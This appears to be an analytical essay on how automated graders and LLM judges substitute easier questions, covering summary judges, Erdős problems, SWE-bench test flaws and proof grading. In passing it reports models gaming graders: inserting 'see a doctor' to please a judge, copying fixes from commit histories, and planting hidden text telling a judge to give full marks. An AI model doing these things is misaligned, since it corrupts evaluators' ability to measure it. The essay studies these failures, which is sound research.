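*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related problem, in which an LLM judge picks a winner between two responses even though the rubric doesn't determine one. The paper calls this "silent value completion" and applies the term to the unsupported decision itself, whatever the judge's reasoning or intent.

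A definition of this kind may not identify a single easier question, because the same verdicts may fit several. If the fluent summaries are also the long ones, a judge that seems to score fluency may really be scoring length. An investigator can then be fairly sure that the judge isn't answering the intended question but still not know which question it is answering.

### One hundred summaries

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to know which of 100 summaries are faithful to their sources. The judge passes every fluent summary and fails the rest.

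| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent (judge passes) | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Not fluent (judge fails) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge correctly grades the 70 summaries that are both faithful and fluent and the 15 that are neither, so its agreement with the truth is 85%. Chance agreement would be 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Many developers would accept these figures. But the judge is wrong about all 15 summaries that are faithful or fluent but not both, so it detects an unfaithful summary only when the summary is also badly written.

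A second judge might assess faithfulness but make random mistakes on 15% of summaries. Its expected agreement is also 85%, but on the 15 summaries where the two questions have different answers, it would make about two mistakes instead of 15. Overall agreement can't distinguish the judges, and a small spot check may not either. If someone checks ten summaries from the same mix, there is about a one in five chance that the two questions have the same answer for all ten.

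The 85% agreement also depends on this mix of summaries. Suppose the developer uses the first judge's verdicts to train the summarising model, and the next version writes 100 fluent summaries, of which 75 are still faithful. The judge passes all 100, so the model's score rises from 80 to 100 with no gain in faithfulness. The judge's agreement with the truth falls to 75%, and its kappa is 0.

### Hard cases

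Suppose a chatbot's reply ends by telling the user to call an ambulance, but a judge overlooks that line and fails the reply for not advising care. This is an ordinary mistake about what the reply contains, and the judge may still be answering the intended question. But if the judge ignores everything after the first paragraph of every reply, it has substituted an easier question, because its verdicts depend on whether the first paragraph advises care.

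Substituting an easier question makes a grader's errors systematic, because they follow the answers to that question, while random errors, or noise, don't follow the answers to any other question. A grader can also be biased without substitution. An examiner who takes two marks off every essay is too harsh, but she may still be judging the quality she was supposed to judge.

Using a proxy isn't substitution if the proxy is openly declared. A developer who lacks the resources to check faithfulness may report fluency scores under that name and let readers judge how useful they are. If a press release then cites the scores as evidence of faithfulness, its writer has made the substitution, even though the grader is unchanged.

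It's less obvious whether an easier question counts as a substitution when it gives the right verdict on every actual case. Suppose a teacher wants to know who can simplify fractions but checks only the final answers, and every student with correct answers used a valid method. All her marks are right. The definition still counts this as substitution, because she would also have given full marks to a student who got 1/4 from 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. The substitution has done no harm so far, and nobody could discover it from this class's marks alone.

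Some shortcuts always give the right answer. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so a grader who tests the sum is answering the original question by a quicker method.

A grader can also answer an easier question by following a badly written rubric exactly. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of how LLMs construct rubrics for legal work, points out that "an evaluator cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". If a law firm wants to know whether a contract review is sound, but the rubric covers only whether the review mentions certain clauses, a grader that follows the rubric will answer the easier question. This meets the definition of substitution because the firm receives the verdict as an answer to what it wanted to know. But the rubric's writer made the substitution, so replacing the grader won't help.

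Contestants who exploit a grader usually take advantage of a substitution that was already there. If a judge passes any reply that mentions a doctor, a chatbot that adds "see a doctor" to every reply produces more replies on which the judge's question and the intended one have different answers, but it doesn't change the question the judge answers. Hidden text in a response that tells the judge to award full marks exploits a security flaw instead. A judge that obeys such text but otherwise assesses the intended quality may still grade ordinary responses well.

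### From loose wording to substitution

The argument that an underspecified criterion leads to substitution has four premises:

1. The wording of the criterion allows several readings.
2. The grader must return one verdict.
3. The reading it adopts tends to be the one that is easiest to check or most familiar from its training.
4. That reading departs from the intended question on cases that matter.

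If all four hold, the grader will get some important cases wrong by answering an easier question, and its users won't know.

Some criteria have only one sensible reading in context, as "seek care" would for a physician reading a conversation about chest pain. The objection to the first premise is that this is usually so, but researchers often create new readings by changing a criterion's wording. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) traces "fluency" through studies that used SummEval, a benchmark of summaries with human scores. The original instructions defined fluency as the quality of individual sentences, which should be well written and grammatical. Of three later studies with LLM judges, one kept this definition but labelled the bottom of its scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition, which included spelling and word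 choice. A third gave no definition and asked which summary was "more fluent relative to the passage", which might easily lead a judge to consider the content as well.

The second premise is true of most grading forms, but grading doesn't require it. A judge could return a verdict for each reading, or report that the criterion doesn't settle the case. Designers sometimes provide a third option and then discourage its use. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of two kinds of automated judge, the third option reads "Insufficient evidence to determine either way (use rarely)". This option also covers only missing evidence, but a judge may have all the evidence it needs and still face two readings of the criterion. Developers have practical reasons for wanting a definite verdict, because they need a number for a training algorithm or a winner for a leaderboard.

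The third premise is the most doubtful, because "easiest" suggests effort, and effort may have no counterpart in a model. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) list the steps of a thorough judgment: identifying every relevant piece of information, recalling or looking up its value, deciding how much weight it deserves, combining the results and comparing the alternatives. People skip steps because they are tiring or slow. An LLM doesn't get tired, and it usually has the criterion and the response in its prompt, so it doesn't need to recall them. A standard LLM also does roughly the same amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces, whether the question is hard or trivial.

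The premise doesn't have to refer to effort. A reading may attract a model because it can be applied using only part of the input, or because similar judgments were common in the model's training data. Some results in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* fit this version. In the study's travel-planning task, each of two responses passes some criteria and fails others. The rubric doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria, and either response can win under weights that it allows. The study also examined 577 picks that had no support in the rubric but stayed the same when the order of the responses changed. All of them went to the response that won on more criteria, even though the test had banned deciding that way. Counting criteria is much simpler than deciding how much each one matters. This result doesn't measure how often judges make unsupported picks.

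Familiarity can also favour the stricter reading. Medical advice about chest pain nearly always stresses urgency, so a model trained on much of it might take "seek care" to mean "seek care now". The third premise is therefore best treated as a tendency to be tested for each judge and criterion. A more capable model won't necessarily remove the problem. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* observes that better reasoning helps a judge carry out a rule but can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits.

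One objection to the fourth premise is that the simple reading is often good enough. Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group defend simple rules in *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. Kahneman's 2011 book describes this as an alternative approach, in a note that Collins quotes in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*. The fluency judge gives the right verdict on 85 of 100 summaries, with far less work than checking the sources. Whether the other 15 matter depends on the use. A reader choosing a news digest may not mind them, but a hospital that summarises patients' notes should care a great deal about the 10 that are fluent but unfaithful. Training against the judge also tends to produce more summaries of this kind.

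Another objection is that the fourth premise assumes an intended question exists, but sometimes the person who wrote the criterion never considered the difficult cases. If a developer had no view on how soon a user should seek care, a judge that passes "see a doctor next week" has filled a gap in the criterion rather than replaced the developer's question, even if the developer dislikes the result.

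### Judges that ignore the definition

The four premises assume that a grader chooses among the readings that the wording allows, but there is evidence that LLM judges often don't. Chehbouni and colleagues report work by Hu and colleagues in which LLMs frequently relied on their own interpretation of widely used criteria for judging text instead of the one in the prompt. The models also conflated distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance. According to the same review, Feuer and colleagues confirmed these findings and showed that judges have strong implicit preferences about how much each quality matters.

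If this is right, a developer may define fluency as grammatical, well-written sentences and still receive scores for something closer to general quality. Underspecification can't explain this, because the definition was clear.

People behave similarly. In a 1994 study that Kahneman describes, participants answered questions about 37 public causes, including how important each one was, how much they would donate and how much moral satisfaction a contribution would give them. The questions produced very similar rankings of the causes. Kahneman interprets this to mean that people had one emotional reaction to each cause and expressed it on every scale.

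However, similar scores don't prove that a judge is conflating two qualities, because good qualities often occur together. In the 100-summary example, a perfect judge of fluency and a perfect judge of faithfulness would give the same verdict on 85 summaries. To show that a judge confuses the two, an investigator would have to vary one and hold the other fixed, as in a flip test. The paper by Chehbouni and colleagues is a position paper that argues against hasty adoption of LLM judges, so it concentrates on their failures. It shows that judges sometimes override a definition but doesn't give a general rate.

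### Necessary, sufficient or only conducive

Substitution can happen even when the question is clearly worded. Hsee's participants valued the dinnerware wrongly although the question was clear, and LLM judges can replace even a defined criterion with their own notion of it. A referee can know exactly what "the proof is correct" means and still pass a paper because its author is famous.

Loose wording also doesn't guarantee that a grader will answer an easier question. The grader may infer the intended reading from context or choose it by luck. It may also choose a reading that takes more work to apply than the intended one, or report that the criterion doesn't settle the case.

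Loose wording makes substitution more likely, because more of the easier questions can pass as readings of the criterion. For example, checking only for a mention of a doctor is a defensible reading of "advises the user to seek care", but not of "tells the user to call emergency services now". Loose wording also makes substitution harder to prove, since the grader's developer can always claim that a disputed verdict follows from the criterion. A developer who tightens a criterion may therefore find more errors, even if the judge's verdicts stay the same.

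## Correct solutions to unintended mathematical problems

A proof can solve a mathematical problem as written and still miss the question its author had in mind, even though mathematicians word their problems more precisely than most rubric writers do and can check a proof line by line. Many known examples involve problems by Paul Erdős, who posed thousands in papers and letters before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these problems on the Erdős Problems website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Erdős sometimes stated a problem unclearly, and Bloom then worked out the most sensible version. Erdős can no longer explain what he meant, so the intended question is sometimes an educated guess.

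### Seven hundred open problems

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind tried its AI system Aletheia on the 700 problems that the website then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and has its own AI verifier to judge them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that the verifier passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded those:

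| Human verdict | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| No definite verdict | 12 |

Some of the 12 responses without a definite verdict were about questions too open-ended to have one.

The verifier passed the 137 flawed responses because it misjudged whether their proofs worked. Rechecking every step would not have caught the 50 correct solutions to unintended problems, because their proofs were valid. These make up nearly four-fifths of the 63 valid proofs. If the team had counted every valid proof as a solved problem, it would have announced 63 solutions instead of 13. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

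The study doesn't show how many good solutions the verifier threw away, since the mathematicians graded only the responses that it had passed.

Most of the unintended readings came from conventions. Many technical terms have more than one accepted meaning, and although Bloom's website explains which definitions it uses, the team hadn't given Aletheia that information. "Convolution", for example, is a way of combining two functions defined on the whole numbers. To find the value at 6, additive convolution uses pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. Feng and colleagues list convolution among the terms that Aletheia confused, and a proof about the wrong kind can still be correct.

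Other problems had lost a condition, either when someone copied them onto the website or, like Problem 75, in Erdős's own papers. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to paint its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. For any ε > 0, once n is large enough, every set of n points in the graph must also include more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

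Aletheia gave a correct, nontrivial answer by applying a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020. Another DeepMind model then solved a stronger version from the same Erdős paper, in which the unconnected points must make up at least a fixed share of the n points. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others. The correct form of the stronger version also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. The model's graph has more than ℵ₁, so its proof works only because that condition was missing.

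### A split over Problem 1051

The mathematicians also disagreed about whether one proof was valid. Four of the five who graded Aletheia's original solution to Problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it because an important step rested on the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply", which this grader thought lacked rigour. The other four thought the step was standard enough to need no further detail. The five still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses a solution from a different run.

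Even "the proof is correct", which normally has one reading, can mean either that every step is true or that the writer has justified every step in enough detail. A proof that skips a true step passes only under the first reading. LLM judges that mark competition proofs also have to choose between these readings. The study reports this single split in a footnote and gives no overall rate of disagreement, so it's hard to know how common such cases are.

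### Problem 124 and the missing condition

Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements, gives two versions. In the loose one, you choose some different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, to serve as bases. They must satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

From each base, you may take one number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. Can you make every sufficiently large whole number by adding the numbers you take?

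The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. One way to make 25 is 13 + 4 + 8, because 13 is 111 in base 3, 4 is 10 in base 4, and 8 is 11 in base 7.

A number with only 0s and 1s in base d is a sum of different powers of d. The question is therefore whether you can make every large number by adding entries from a combined list of the powers of all the bases, using each entry at most once. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27.

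By a known result, Brown's criterion, you can make every whole number if such a list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it. For any power x on the list greater than 1, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums for all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1. So every entry meets the criterion, and the answer to the loose version is yes.

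The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. It allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, for a fixed k of at least 1, and requires that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. With k = 1, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and the easy argument fails because the list has no 1. The condition on common factors is necessary because if all the bases were even, every sum would be even.

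In two problem collections from 1997, Erdős stated the problem without that condition. The question then makes sense only if the sums may include 1, and allowing 1 makes it easy. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran the problem through Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic that writes proofs for the Lean proof checker. Aristotle proved the version without the condition.

In an online discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom accepted the proof as a correct solution to a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one place, but considered it to be at the level of a competition problem and noted that it didn't seem to help with the harder version. He suggested that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. There is some evidence against it, because the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument,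 which Bloom took as a weak sign that its four authors had overlooked it. If so, Erdős may have meant to ask the easy question without realising that it was easy.

### Problem 728 and its reconstruction

Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The loose version asks for whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn for some small ε, such that

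a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! and a + b − n > C log n.

The interesting question is how large the gap a + b − n can be. If b = n, the two products are identical, so the first divides the second for any a. The gap then equals a, which is far larger than C log n when n is large. A note in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* calls this version trivial.

The repaired version puts an upper limit on the gap. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, also keeps a and b well below n. For any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there should be infinitely many solutions in which a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, and

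C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

This rules out b = n. Small cases show why the repaired question is harder. With n = 10 and b = 5, a = 7 works because 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!, but a = 8 fails because 10! × 3! is 4.5 times 8! × 5!.

Sothanaphan also records that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle had translated it into Lean. The website's wording of the problem was vague at the time, and Barreto's proof settled one interpretation. Other users of the site's forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and agreed that the proof was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the version they had identified. It produced a new argument, and by 6 January Aristotle had a formal proof of that version too.

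The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. That seems fair, because the forum users chose the intended version before anyone had a proof of it, so they didn't choose it to fit the proof. But they were still inferring what Erdős wanted from an unclear text. Tao later added that methods from an earlier paper by Carl Pomerance also solve the problem. He thought the AI solution was the first to address it explicitly partly because the original wording was poor and allowed unwanted trivial solutions.

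### What a proof checker certifies

Lean's checker accepted Aristotle's proofs of Problems 124 and 728, but this didn't show whether either proved the right statement. A much shorter proof of the trivial version of Problem 728 would also pass. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) treats checking the proof and judging whether the statement matches the problem as separate tasks.

Translating a problem into a formal language can introduce new errors. When news of the proof of Problem 124 spread, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that the first step was for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement. The formal version did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof happened not to use. If it had, the checker would still have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have been weaker than the informal problem.

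The statement came from a public library of 7,559 statements in Lean, which mathematicians and AI developers maintain together. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the library and sorts its errors by origin. In a translation error, the informal problem is accurate and explicit, but the formal statement doesn't match it. In an underspecification error, the informal problem leaves out a detail that its readers would supply. In a source error, the informal problem isn't what its author intended, as with Problem 75.

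Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements, of which 48% were misrepresentations and 35% were semantic errors. Both are errors in translating a problem that was already clear, so loose or mistaken wording in the source can explain at most 17% of the fixed errors. The true share of source errors is probably higher, because fixing one may take a specialist in the field, while a Lean expert can often correct a bad translation alone, and these percentages cover only errors that people found and fixed.

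Lean's conventions can easily introduce such a fault. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so an expression such as a + b − n doesn't always have its usual meaning. DeepMind's statement of Problem 728 gives the lower limit on the gap as a + b > n + C log n, which avoids the subtraction.

Attempts to formalise a problem can also improve its original wording. Problem 978 asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, there are infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. But for some polynomials, such a prime power divides f(n) for every n, so the answer is trivially no. A specialist would exclude those cases without mentioning them. After several attempts at a formal version, the informal problem now excludes them explicitly and also requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power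 of two.

The library's maintainers also look for faulty statements by regularly running DeepMind's AlphaProof on the collection to try to prove or disprove each one. When it succeeds, inspection usually reveals a fault in the statement rather than a discovery. Contributors also add small test theorems about their definitions, such as known special cases. Both methods work best when a mistake makes a statement unexpectedly easy or plainly false, and are less likely to catch a mistake that leaves the statement about as hard as the intended problem.

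### Fixing the statement or asking referees

An earlier DeepMind project shows why the choice of statement matters even when every proof is formal. Its agent tried all 353 Erdős statements then in the library and resolved nine. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts only four problems among these as unambiguously resolved. The answer to one part of Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. Density is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. If that share keeps fluctuating as one counts further, the set has no exact density, but it still has an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version remains open.

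Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, fixes the interpretation of each problem in advance. An AI system must prove or disprove each of the benchmark's 68 conjectures in Lean. The library already had statements for 50 of them, and where it offered several, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. An automated pipeline formalised the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each result. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves the identical statement. It also rejects proofs that assume the result or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

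This makes it very hard for a solver to switch to an easier question unnoticed, and every system faces the same questions. But the questions still depend on Bloom's interpretation of Erdős. When a problem had several candidate versions, he chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. This is sensible for a benchmark because it removes trivial readings, but Erdős may sometimes have meant an easier version. If Bloom has missed a loophole, Comparator will accept a proof that uses it.

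The benchmark also excludes problems that are difficult to state with Lean's mathematical library. A system may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean because the argument relies on published results that nobody has formalised. With $300 and up to 72 hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored 0%. At least some of the problems could be solved, as Epoch AI (2026), which runs the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 as solved since August 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

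First Proof, another test of AI systems on research mathematics, relies on human judgment instead. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, so a living person knows what each problem means. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing whose work they were reading. They considered novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

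A referee can notice that a valid proof answers the wrong question, even for problems that nobody knows how to state in Lean. But reviewing 39 submissions with two or three referees each takes 78 to 117 reports, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system. Referees can also disagree, as the five mathematicians did over Problem 1051. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the problems are limited in number and may not be hard enough for current systems, though they created a competing benchmark and so have some stake in the comparison.

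The two methods could be combined with fairly little work. A score of 3% on 68 conjectures means about two accepted proofs, so an expert could read every one and check for loopholes. If AI systems start solving most of the conjectures, the expert could begin with the proofs that are surprisingly short.

### Is the literal answer the setter's fault?

Some readers will feel that a solver who answers the question as written has done nothing wrong, and that the setter should have written what they meant. This is largely true in the DeepMind study. Aletheia didn't have the website's definitions, and the mistake in Problem 75 was Erdős's own, so it would be odd to hold either against the system.

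But what the proof is worth doesn't depend on who is at fault for the wording. If the website had marked Problem 728 as solved because b = n works, it would have misled its readers about what mathematicians know. For the same reason, the 50 unintended solutions can't count as progress on the problems Erdős meant to pose, even if each is a fair answer to its prompt.

A solver also often has clues that a problem is misstated, such as finding a one-line solution to an expert's unsolved problem. A careful mathematician would then check the wording before announcing anything. But the ease of a solution isn't a reliable guide to whether the statement is wrong. According to Bloom, Problem 124 had been open for decades mainly because few people had tried it, so an easy solution didn't prove that the statement was wrong. Problem 75 was misstated even though its solution wasn't easy.

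The objection is more persuasive when setters rewrite a problem after seeing the solution. If they can always reply that they meant something harder, no solver can succeed. This is a good reason to publish exact statements in advance, as FrontierMath Erdős does. But someone still has to repair a faulty statement, and people often discover the fault through a literal solution. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised statements for the problems that Aletheia had solved in an unintended sense.

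Solving the literal problem becomes a substitution only when somebody reports the result as an answer to the intended problem without mentioning the difference. Feng and colleagues avoided this by following Tao's advice to publish the full breakdown of verdicts. Erdős Problem 731 uses the word "reasonable" without defining it, so Li (2026) names the definition he adopted in both the abstract and the title, *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 under Dyadic Regularity*. A reader who thinks Erdős meant something else can see that, on their reading, the problem may still be open.

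## What automated graders measure in place of the criterion

The unintended solutions to the Erdős problems came to light because mathematicians read every proof that the verifier had passed. Most automated grading has no such second reading, so the person who uses the verdict learns only that a patch passed or that an answer won. In several fields, researchers have had experts regrade such work, or have built cases where the intended question and an easier one have different answers. Much of this work concerns five replacements:

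| Intended question | Easier question |
|---|---|
| Is this a good change to the software? | Do the tests pass? |
| Is the proof valid? | Is the final answer right, or does this look like a proof? |
| Is the document relevant? | Do the query's words appear in it? |
| Is this the better answer? | Is it long, fluent and confident? |
| Did the model give usable dangerous help? | Did the model comply? |

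### Passing tests and good software

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project has since resolved. A model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs hidden tests, some to check the new behaviour and some to check that the old behaviour still works.

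The original developer wrote the tests for the new behaviour to check one particular fix. A grader built from them can therefore reject a good patch that works differently, or accept a patch that fails somewhere the developer had no reason to test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is mostly about the first kind of error. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced details of the original implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

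One of the issues is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the original developer happened to create. The issue doesn't mention this function, so a working patch that uses another name fails with an import error. Another issue is about a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic that misses the root 0. The original change also fixed two other problems, and the tests check all three fixes.

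OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% were.

A model can pass a test with an unstated requirement if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that introduced it. On such a task, a pass is better evidence of what was in the training data than of programming skill.

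OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range doesn't count tests that check too little, since those make a task easier to pass.

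The agents and the engineers disagreed most about lenient tests, which the agents judged to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because the reviewers saw only flagged tasks and the filter that flagged them relied partly on traces of failed attempts. A lenient test produces a pass, which nobody has a reason to investigate. Some models also passed without solving the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

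Reviewing patches that pass automated tests shows how often the tests accept bad ones. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing who had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points above their adjusted acceptance rates.

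Whether these refusals show a fault in the tests depends on the maintainers' reasons. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. In those cases, the reader makes the substitution by taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can finish 60% of real issues. Other patches broke unrelated code or didn't resolve the issue, so the test results were wrong even about whether the bug was fixed.

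METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. A human contributor can revise after feedback, while the models had one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. There was some sign that maintainer acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

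The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found wrongly rejected patches for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the samples differ. OpenAI picked the problems most likely to have unfair tests, and its engineers looked for faults that would make a correct patch fail. The maintainers judged patches that had actually failed, and a patch that fails an unfair test may well be wrong anyway.

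### Right answers and valid proofs

The leading models of early 2025 scored about as well as top human contestants in mathematics competitions with numerical answers. Exact-match graders can mark these contests easily, but a solver can get the right number by spotting a pattern in small cases and assuming it continues.

To see what such scores left out, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution out of 7. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42 (30%), and seven models scored below 5%. The experts often found models generalising from small cases without proof, or calling a crucial step "trivial" and skipping it.

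Petrov and colleagues also tried three LLM judges, each with the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. These are some of the average totals out of 42:

| Solutions by | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
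| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

Two of the judges gave generous marks to almost everything, often for incorrect or unjustified reasoning. The o3-mini judge ranked QwQ first of the eleven models, which Petrov and colleagues suspect was because QwQ writes simple solutions that are easy to follow. The two models that o3-mini marked lowest tended to present several attempts at once or in a chaotic order. This would fit a judge that responds to how a proof reads, but that explanation is a guess made after seeing the marks. The o4-mini judge came much closer to the experts overall, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points.

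Proof graders have improved since then, at least in their average grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced ProofAutoGrader and compared it with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The grader's average grades for the models had a correlation with the experts' averages of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But a grader that gave every solution two points more than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them, and random errors on single proofs largely cancel out in an average. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking when the grade of an individual proof matters.

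In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues published a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They planted errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, producing 48 solutions that mostly still read like valid proofs. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between the two marks. Two human experts reached 0.76. With standard prompting, no LLM reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

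Judges that graded only on whether a text looks like a proof would be expected to mark too high. In a closer comparison of four models, three did, Kimi-K2.5 by about two points out of 7 and Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B by between one and two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed best with the experts, marked slightly too low. Grading on appearance may therefore explain the scores of some of these judges, but not all of them. None of the four was among the strongest models by the time the study appeared, and 48 solutions to six problems are too few to support fine distinctions.

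The grading procedure also affected agreement. Ospanov and colleagues built a grader that has the model write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair the defences are. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.46 with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings, using the best existing prompt, to 0.63 with this grader. DeepSeek's stayed at 0.66. Some of the models could evidently grade better than they did when asked directly for a mark.

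The new procedure needs a reference solution, which also helps judges in other ways. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that cheap judges matched the accuracy of frontier ones on 1,000 olympiad proofs when each judge had a reference. Earlier work by Ma and colleagues had found cheap judges about 10% behind. The reference probably helps because it leaves the judge less to verify on its own. But it also lets the judge answer another easier question, whether the proof resembles the reference, and a judge that does this may fail a valid proof that takes a different route.

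New research usually comes without a reference. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas, the intermediate results of mathematical research. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that an LLM judge had passed and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model. These percentages are rough because there were so few proofs per model, but even at the highest rate, about one passed proof in six was wrong.

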